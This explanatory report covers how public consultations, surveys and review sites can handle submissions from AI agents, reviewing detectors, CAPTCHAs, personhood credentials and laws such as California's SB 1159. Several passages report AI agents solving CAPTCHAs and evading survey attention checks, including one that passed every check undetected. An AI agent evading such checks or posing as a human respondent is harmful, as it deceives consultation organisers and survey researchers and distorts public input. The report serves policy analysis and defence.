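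Whether human writing gets flagged as AI-generated depends heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Four detectors flagged fewer than 1% of these human texts, while six flagged at least 88%. After professional editing by a person, the share flagged by one detector rose from 25% to 32%, while the share flagged by another fell from 17% to 8%. The study used each detector's default settings and had no native speakers for comparison, so its results show how much the detectors disagree, but not how biased each one is.

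Detectors may perform worst in languages with few speakers online. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh. A city that takes comments in a dozen languages would have to test its detector in each of them, and it may not have the staff. Detectors can also be biased against some people writing in English, though the evidence for one suspected case, autistic writers, is slight. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) found that a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts in Reddit's autism forums and 1.5% in general ones.

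### Puzzles and attention checks

A presence check tests whether a person is filling in the form, regardless of the wording. The most familiar is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The best agent solved 90% of them on a clean page, 79% on a cluttered one and 62% of the harder versions. When the test also examined how an agent reached its answer, the best score was 45%. The agents ran on models from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have since come out, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

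Online surveys use similar checks, including attention checks, which test whether a respondent is reading the questions. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that evaded 99.8% of 6,000 attempts to detect it, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) adds that 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. That would have cost at most $2.60 a poll, though the low cost reflects how close those polls were as much as what the agent could do.

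Since Westwood showed what an agent could do, others have tried to measure how often agents take surveys. A study covered by Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies were probably not written by a person. At a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16%. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not check it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, replied in an open letter that Westwood's side had overstated the threat.

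Independent researchers have since produced better evidence. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 checks to 211 people who took the survey in person. This showed that some of the checks were hard for people, with more than 16% failing them. Five checks worked well: only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every commercial AI agent with simple instructions failed at least one. On seven survey platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk. Some of these respondents may have been people who broke the rules, for example by pasting in answers, so the figures are not an exact count of agents. But both studies found the fewest problems at Prolific and other platforms that screen people well, and the most at Mechanical Turk.

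Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could pass the five checks. The checks caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer, who knew every check and could practise on the survey, built an agent that they never caught. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, so anyone using it to earn the $1 fee would lose money. A campaign could easily afford it. At that price, thirty letters to a council would cost $187, and an industry group spent $4.2 million on the net neutrality comments in 2017. A consultation form is also open to anyone for weeks, so a campaign would have time to study it.

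Checks designed for surveys would also flag real people in a consultation. A resident who pastes in a letter she wrote elsewhere, or dictates one because she can't type, might look like a machine. The checks cannot tell whether someone has already taken part, so even a strict one would let the same person in 86 times. A person can also help an agent pass. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with one commercial agent, a third of its surveys passed.

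Zhang and colleagues found that platforms with low failure rates had enrolment procedures that appeared to stop anyone from launching many agents at once. These identity checks seem to have protected the platforms.

### Proving that a distinct person stands behind a submission

Email confirmation is the easiest identity check. The venue sends a link to the address on the submission and counts the submission only if somebody clicks the link. This check is widely used and excludes only people without email. It would have caught some of the forged letters in Southern California, but email addresses are free, and one operator can have thousands. UK Parliament's petition site asks signers to confirm by email, yet 77,000 fraudulent signatures had to be removed from its 2016 referendum petition. Experts quoted by Planning Magazine suggest also asking for a ZIP code, or asking a question that establishes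 a commenter's stake, such as whether they cycle regularly. These questions intrude little on residents' privacy, but an operator can invent the answers as easily as the names.

Government digital identity is much stronger. A public body checks someone's documents once and gives them a login that other services can rely on. India's Aadhaar system has enrolled more than a billion people, and European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The United States has no national equivalent. Such a login excludes people who lack the right documents or a suitable phone, and some of them, such as recent migrants, may be the people a rule affects most. It can also tell the government who wrote each comment. US law currently lets an employee report that her company evades a safety rule without giving her name, but she might not write at all if she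 had to log in first. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, whose side lost the vote on gas heaters, told Planning Magazine that such safeguards will discourage people from taking part.

Biometric proof of personhood checks a part of the body instead of documents. *Linking Souls to Humans* (2023) describes how an issuer can measure a palm, an iris or a fingerprint and allow each person to register only once. The best-known scheme, World, scans irises. It had registered more than ten million people by 2025, which is far too few for a public consultation to rely on. The Spanish data protection agency ordered it to stop scanning in Spain in 2024. People who live far from a scanner cannot join, and others will refuse because nobody can replace an iris pattern after a leak.

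Biometric checks also become harder as a scheme grows, because each applicant's scan has to differ from everyone else's. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. After ten million people have registered, the next applicant has about a 1% chance of being turned away as a duplicate, and after a hundred million, the chance is nearly 10%.

A personhood credential tries to keep the assurance of these checks without telling the venue who somebody is. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler and colleagues, sets out the procedure:

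1. In enrolment, a person goes to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer satisfies itself that she is real and that it has not given her a credential before.
2. She keeps the credential, for example on her phone.
3. In usage, a venue asks for evidence that she holds one. Her phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
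4. The venue receives a code that stays the same each time she returns, so it can spot a second submission. Other venues receive different codes, so they cannot combine their records of her.

The guarantee covers one issuer at a time. If a petition site accepted credentials from five issuers that did not compare their lists, one person could sign five times. A site that accepted only one issuer would exclude everyone that issuer turned away. The credentials were still largely a proposal when *Personhood Credentials* (2025) recommended how to design them, and a council could not assume today that its residents have them.

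Even a perfect credential hides only a user's name, and her writing can still identify her. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could identify the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone. It also named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. Most residents face little risk, since a related model identified fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported having no information about. Somebody who writes a lot online should assume that an official with a chatbot could work out who she is.

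People can lend or sell their credentials, so a credential can't prove that its holder wrote, or even read, what was submitted with it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher found Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale on Facebook. Some of the people who traded their contact details for a discounted film in 2017 would presumably lend a credential for as little. But requiring credentials does limit how many comments a campaign can fake. Copying 1.4 million names from a data breach costs almost nothing, whereas sending 1.4 million comments with credentials would require 1.4 million willing lenders. If they charged $5 each, the campaign would cost $7 million, and any of them could tell a journalist.

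### Identifiers for agents

A venue could ask agents to identify themselves instead of asking people to prove that they are human. An agent identifier is a signed code that the agent attaches to each request, which the venue can check against a public register. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests in 2025. The signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's product but not which customer sent it. Accountability also requires a link from the agent to its principal, and someone must have checked that the principal exists. Otherwise an operator could register a thousand agents under a thousand invented names, and the false attributions would be in the register instead of the letters.

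Where both links hold, an official can group everything from one principal, block an agent that misbehaves and know whom to sue. This would have saved Wikipedia's volunteers from guessing who operated the agents they blocked. A principal could stay anonymous to the public if the registrar knew her identity and revealed it only to a court.

Like labels, identifiers work only if operators choose to use them. A venue cannot tell an agent's submission without an identifier from a person's, because nearly everything people write will lack one too. It could refuse all submissions without an identifier, but people would then need a credential of their own. A strict labelling rule for agents therefore requires an identity check for humans, which would exclude some people.

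Some operators still have good reason to identify their agents. A tenants' group wants the council to know who is speaking, and an honest company may want its agent to avoid the blocks that websites place on unknown bots. If identified agents get faster service or permission to submit in bulk, more operators will accept the identifier.

### Which rules the checks can support

| Rule | Check it depends on | How well the check works |
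|---|---|---|
| Exclude all AI text | Text detector | Well for long English passages, but it also excludes people who had help |
| Exclude autonomous agents | Presence check | Catches careless operators and misses determined ones |
| One submission per person | Digital identity or personhood credential | Well, apart from lending and selling; email confirmation is much weaker |
| Labelling | Agent identifier, plus proof of personhood for everyone else | Well with both, and only for honest operators without the second |
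| Separate channel | Agent identifier | Well for agents that use the channel, but it does not keep others out of the main one |
| Accountable principal | Agent identifier tied to a verified principal | Well for agents that apply for admission |

The first two rules are versions of a ban, and neither has a check that would let a venue enforce it fairly against someone determined to break it. California's SB 1159 had a similar gap. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), the bill as introduced excluded AI systems from terms such as "member of the public" but did not say how an agency should recognise an AI system. A ban may still be worth declaring, as the Mastodon server's administrators decided, but it would stop the tenants' group's labelled agent more reliably than it would stop a forger.

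A limit of one submission per person avoids this difficulty. It excludes people without the credential, so it suits a petition better than a consultation, where one anonymous comment might contain an important fact, such as an error in a drainage calculation. A consultation could still consider the content of anonymous comments but count only verified people when it reports how many were for or against.

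Detectors and presence checks are still useful for choosing which submissions to investigate. If 3,000 letters on one side suddenly arrive and a detector flags most of them, an official has a reason to check with a random sample of the senders, using contact details from another source. A resident who was wrongly flagged would then spend a few minutes on the telephone instead of having her letter automatically rejected.

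## What laws and official rules now say

### Who counts as a person in California

California's governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026, so the state now has a law on how AI agents may deal with its public bodies. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* records no vote against the bill at any stage. It passed the Assembly by 74 to 0 and its final Senate vote by 37 to 0. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, sets no starting date of its own, so the act should take effect on 1 January 2027. It has three main provisions:

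1. A definition. In seven state laws, words such as "person" and "member of the public" do not include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. These laws cover public records, the legislature's records, meetings of state bodies, meetings of local bodies, rulemaking and hearings, environmental review, and coastal planning.
2. An allowance. A natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, may use AI for her own dealings with an agency if their volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".
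3. A prohibition. Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before a government agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it.

| Case | Likely treatment under SB 1159 |
|---|---|
| A resident signs a letter that her chatbot drafted | Allowed |
| A nurse's agent comments overnight without showing her the text | Probably allowed, since the allowance names autonomous agents and does not require approval |
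| An operator's agents send 5,000 letters under invented names | Forbidden, but the act sets no penalty |
| The same operator signs all 5,000 with his own name | Outside the allowance because of the volume, but no provision tells the agency what to do with them |
| A tenants' group has an agent send one labelled comment | Unclear, since the allowance covers only natural persons |
| A simple script enters copied names on a sign-in form | Probably outside the prohibition, which applies only to AI |

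The definition settles who counts as a person, but not what an agency should do with a submission from anything else, so it is less of a ban than it looks. Its clearest effect is probably on the duties that agencies owe to persons. An agency normally has ten days to decide whether to release requested records, and it could now argue that a request from an agent with no human behind it doesn't trigger that deadline. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), that no agency treated AI as a person anyway, so it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have".

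The allowance depends on how much an agent does, not on how independently it acts. The act is therefore closer to a cap than to an exclusion, though it sets no number. The phrase "engagement with a governmental agency" suggests that officials should count submissions to each agency separately. If so, a reporter's agent could send the same request to all 58 counties, because each county would receive only one. An agent that objects to every housing project before a single council is harder to classify, since a few determined residents already do that by hand. If most residents begin to use agents, ordinary participation will come to include far more letters than it does now.

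### The case for SB 1159 and the objections

Cabaldon argued that people were using AI agents to overwhelm agencies and drown out genuine citizens. Associations of cities and counties supported him, arguing that automated submissions use up staff time and crowd out residents. The point about staff time is their strongest, because a clerk who has to answer a thousand automated records requests has less time for requests from residents.

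The evidence from Cabaldon and the local governments was weaker. Both relied on the gas heater vote in Southern California and described the 20,000 emails as AI-generated, which nobody has established. The local governments also wrote that "many" people had denied sending the messages when staff checked, but only three had.

The second reason the act's findings give for the definition is that AI systems lack consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgement and membership of the political community. But a corporation isn't conscious either, and these laws still treat it as a person. A better reason for the difference is that identifiable people are accountable for what a corporation submits. That would also be true of an agent with a named principal, so this reason supports a rule about accountability better than a rule about AI.

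Two groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, objected that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans. To decide accurately, they would probably have to intrude on commenters' privacy, even though California's open-meetings law lets people speak to a local council without giving their names. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, feared that an agency could refuse to release records by declaring the requester to be an AI. Both argued that agencies could already push back on overbroad or burdensome requests, whether or not AI had written them.

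The committee responded with amendments that added the allowance and the prohibition. These address the risk to disabled people who rely on AI, but not the objection about who decides. The final text sets no standard of proof, does not require an agency to notify the person, and creates no appeal process. A person can sue under existing law if an agency wrongly refuses them records, but a resident may never find out that an official discounted their comment.

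### Companies and the verification tool

The act still counts companies as persons, but its allowance mentions only natural persons, so it can be read in two opposite ways. In the first reading, the company itself is the person commenting, and its software is just a tool, like a word processor. A company could then send any number of comments through agents, while a resident would have to stay within ordinary limits. In the second, the act deliberately leaves companies out of the allowance, and a comment submitted by a company's agent does not come from a person. A tenants' group would then have less freedom to use an agent than any of its members.

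The first reading seems more natural, since the act says that AI isn't a person but never says that a person who uses AI stops being one. It also leaves the larger gap, because companies and the consultants they hire ran the biggest campaigns. The ban on false representation covers companies, but only if they act knowingly. A client would probably escape it if no one could show that the client knew of its contractors' fraud, as with the broadband companies in the net neutrality case.

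SB 1159 also has an enforcement gap. It lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to determine whether AI is present, and refers to a separate statute for the tool's criteria. The governor signed an update to that statute, SB 1000, on the same day. According to the text published by CalMatters, SB 1000 requires AI companies to provide a free tool that assesses whether "image, video, or audio content" came from their own systems. The list omits text, although the statute's definition of generative AI includes systems that produce it. The tool therefore cannot check letters, emails or records requests, which SB 1159's supporters complained about.

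The tool might help with a fake witness who appears by video at a hearing, which Cabaldon also mentioned. Someone would have to record the video, upload it, and perhaps try several companies' tools, because each tool has to recognise only its own company's output. The tool also depends on a hidden mark left by the AI system, which explains the renaming of what the law used to call an "AI detection tool", as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000*.

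SB 1159 neither forbids agencies from using commercial text detectors nor gives them special authority to do so. A detector's result would not settle the legal issue, because one might well flag the library resident's letter, which the act allows.

### Federal advice on comments

US federal agencies rely mainly on advice. Federal law invites comments from "interested persons", and in a 2021 recommendation the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) raised the same issue of who counts. It observed that computer-generated comments might cause difficulties under that phrase but did not say whether they qualify.

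The Conference's practical advice suggests that computer-generated comments can still matter. If an agency relies on a comment that it knows to be computer-generated, the Conference asks it to say so when it publishes the final rule. People whose names were used on forged comments should be able to report this, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove the comment or make it anonymous. But if the agency relies on what the comment said, it should keep an anonymous version in the public record. An agent's correction to a drainage calculation could therefore stay in the record even if the agent had signed it with a stolen name. This is a sensible way to keep useful facts, but it would not work for testimony, which depends on who is giving it.

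The Conference defined a computer-generated comment as one whose "substantive content" came from software rather than from humans. That definition would not cover the comment from the resident who gave a chatbot her notes. It also would not cover comments that a campaigner made by having a model reword his own arguments under the names of invented residents, and only the advice on false attribution would apply to him.

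The Conference suggested that agencies use reCAPTCHA or something similar to check that commenters are human, but AI agents can now solve many such puzzles. Checks on the main federal site also don't cover all comments because, as Marcum and Paine point out, several agencies run their own systems. One of them is the FCC, which ran the net neutrality consultation.

Efforts to go beyond advice have been slow. In 2023 an executive order told the White House's regulatory review office to consider guidance or tools for handling mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023). The next year a House committee approved a bill based on the 2021 recommendation, with support from both parties (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2024). GAO found that the IRS still lacks specific guidance on mass comments.

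The Conference has now reopened the subject. It began looking for consultants in April 2026, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), and on 26 October it asked the public how agencies should process comments. PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026) gives the deadline as 28 December, so a new recommendation can't come before 2027. The Conference could usefully settle whether an agency must answer a significant point raised by an AI agent. An agency that ignored such a point because it came from an AI agent could end up defending a rule with a known error.

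### Laws on disclosure

California has had a narrower law on disguised bots since 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in the state with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The deception must also concern the content of the message and aim to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable.

The earlier law covers a bot that poses as a happy customer to sell a kettle. It does not cover comments on a public consultation, which involve neither a sale nor an election, so it would allow thousands of letters about a library from disguised bots. SB 1159's prohibition fills part of that gap. The earlier law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". The Zurich researchers on Reddit approved every comment before an account posted it, so the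 law might not have applied to them even if it had covered every purpose.

The European Union's AI Act is broader. Article 50 has several duties that bear on these venues:

- Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt.
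- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

The act's duties on users of AI wouldn't apply to the library resident, because they exclude personal, non-professional activity. A company that runs agents on a political forum would probably have to disclose them, unless an employee checked the posts. It is much less clear whether a letter to an official counts as informing the public, because its purpose is to persuade one reader.

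The article's exception for reviewed text follows the distinction between AI-assisted and autonomous participation more closely than California's volume limit does. Like that distinction, the exception is hard for outsiders to check. The marks on text may not help much either, because an operator can remove many of them by having another model reword the text.

Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes a statement in which the European experts who chaired work on the accompanying code of practice confirmed that date for the marking rules. The date may be later for systems already on the market, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving their providers longer to mark output.

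### Fake reviews

The law on reviews is more settled because it has never depended on detecting whether a machine wrote them. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. A review from an invented customer breaks the rule whether an AI or a person wrote it. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

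If an operator's agents post 90 reviews that accurately repeat what ten real buyers wrote about a kettle, the reviews still falsely imply that there were 90 reviewers. If an agent tested accounting software for a month and posted a review labelled as written by an agent, the review would probably be lawful, because it would not claim to come from a human customer. The rule is aimed at businesses, so it does little about a private individual who posts false reviews out of spite.

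Enforcement has been light so far. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. The same month it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool had offered to generate reviews. The FTC had obtained the order a year earlier, arguing that the tool gave subscribers the means to deceive. Under new leadership, the agency decided that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Responsibility therefore falls mainly on whoever posts or buys a review, rather than on the model's supplier. This seems right for a general chatbot, which diners use to write up real meals, but it leaves the FTC to pursue many small sellers.

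The UK and the EU also put a duty on the sites. Since April 2025, British law has banned fake reviews and required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps against fakes. The competition regulator can fine offenders up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. Since 2022, EU law has classed false reviews as always unfair, and a trader who says that reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check. Under the US rule, a site that only hosts other people's reviews generally has no such duty. The European approach suits AI-written fakes better, because a shop can check reviewers against its sales records and shoppers can't.

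### Automated trading

Financial regulators have long allowed programs to trade, subject to rules on their conduct. The EU's MiFID II directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a program sets the details of orders with little or no human involvement. A firm that trades this way must notify its regulator, test its programs, limit the orders they can send and plan for failures. Exchanges must be able to halt trading after a sharp price movement and identify which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm produced each order and who was responsible for it.

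These rules require both labelling and an accountable principal, and they work because an exchange knows who its members are before they send any orders. A public consultation has no members, so its organisers could demand the same information from an organisation that registers an agent for bulk submissions, but not from everyone who writes in.

In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives exchanges, proposed requiring some automated traders to register and keep their source code available for inspection. Traders objected strongly to the source code requirement. The CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted looser, general principles that leave each exchange to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. In 2024 its staff added that firms' existing duties apply whether or not they use AI.

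Kalshi is a CFTC-regulated exchange, so bots may trade there, and the bans on wash trading and manipulation apply to whoever operates them. Polymarket's blockchain exchange developed largely outside these rules. In 2022 the company paid $1.4 million to settle CFTC charges that it had offered unregistered contracts, and it agreed to stop offering contracts that violated US law. It has since returned to the United States through a licensed exchange. Some national authorities in Europe treat prediction markets as gambling, so rules written for financial exchanges may not apply to those markets in their countries.

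Even on a regulated exchange, the law has trouble with agents that cause harm nobody intended. Under US law, spoofing, or placing orders to mislead other traders, requires an intent to cancel those orders. Competition law's main rule against price-fixing requires an agreement. Algorithms that each learn to trade timidly, as in the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, have made no agreement, and their owners may not know they are doing it. An exchange could set rules on the market's design, such as how orders are matched, which would apply without proof of anyone's state of mind.

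### Free speech

US constitutional law limits a government's power to make people prove who they are. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, under which Ohio had fined a woman $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law that required everyone to identify themselves before posting about politics online would raise the same problem, even if its purpose was to exclude bots.

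In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could generally disclose the names of people who signed a referendum petition, partly because disclosure helps expose fraudulent signatures. Signers who can show that they would probably face threats or harassment may still seek an exception. The ruling gives governments fairly firm legal grounds for checking the identities of people who sign official petitions, especially if the names stay private. They have much weaker grounds for checking identities in a forum for political argument.

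In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court found that members of the public have no general constitutional right to a hearing from officials who are making policy. An agency's duty to consider comments comes from statute, so a legislature can decide whose comments an agency must consider. SB 1159's definition is therefore probably constitutional as applied to AI agents. An official who used it to dismiss a human critic would have a much weaker legal case, because a government that opens a forum may not exclude people for their views.

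In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued that even a simple bot disclosure requirement is harder to defend than it seems, mainly because of enforcement problems. If an official accuses an anonymous account of being an undisclosed bot, the person behind it can clear herself only by showing that she is human, which may mean revealing who she is. People could also report opponents as bots to unmask or silence them. Lamo and Calo therefore preferred rules for particular harms and settings to a general duty to disclose. Oakland Privacy made a similar argument against SB 1159.

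The objection is strong where speakers may stay anonymous and weaker where the venue already has a good reason to know who they are. It might also weaken if personhood credentials became common.

Courts have not settled whether a bot's output is protected speech. A person who uses a chatbot to write a leaflet has the same rights as one who uses a typewriter. The status of an autonomous agent's posts is less clear, because its operator may never have seen them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to accept that a chatbot's output was speech. The rights of the audience may also protect AI output. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision rested on the rights of the people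 receiving the mail, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. By the same reasoning, a law that barred people from reading AI-written arguments would be vulnerable even if the AI had no rights.

The First Amendment restricts only governments, so a private forum, a review site or Wikipedia can exclude agents or require names without violating it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as the platform's own expression, so a law that forced a private forum to admit agents might be unconstitutional.
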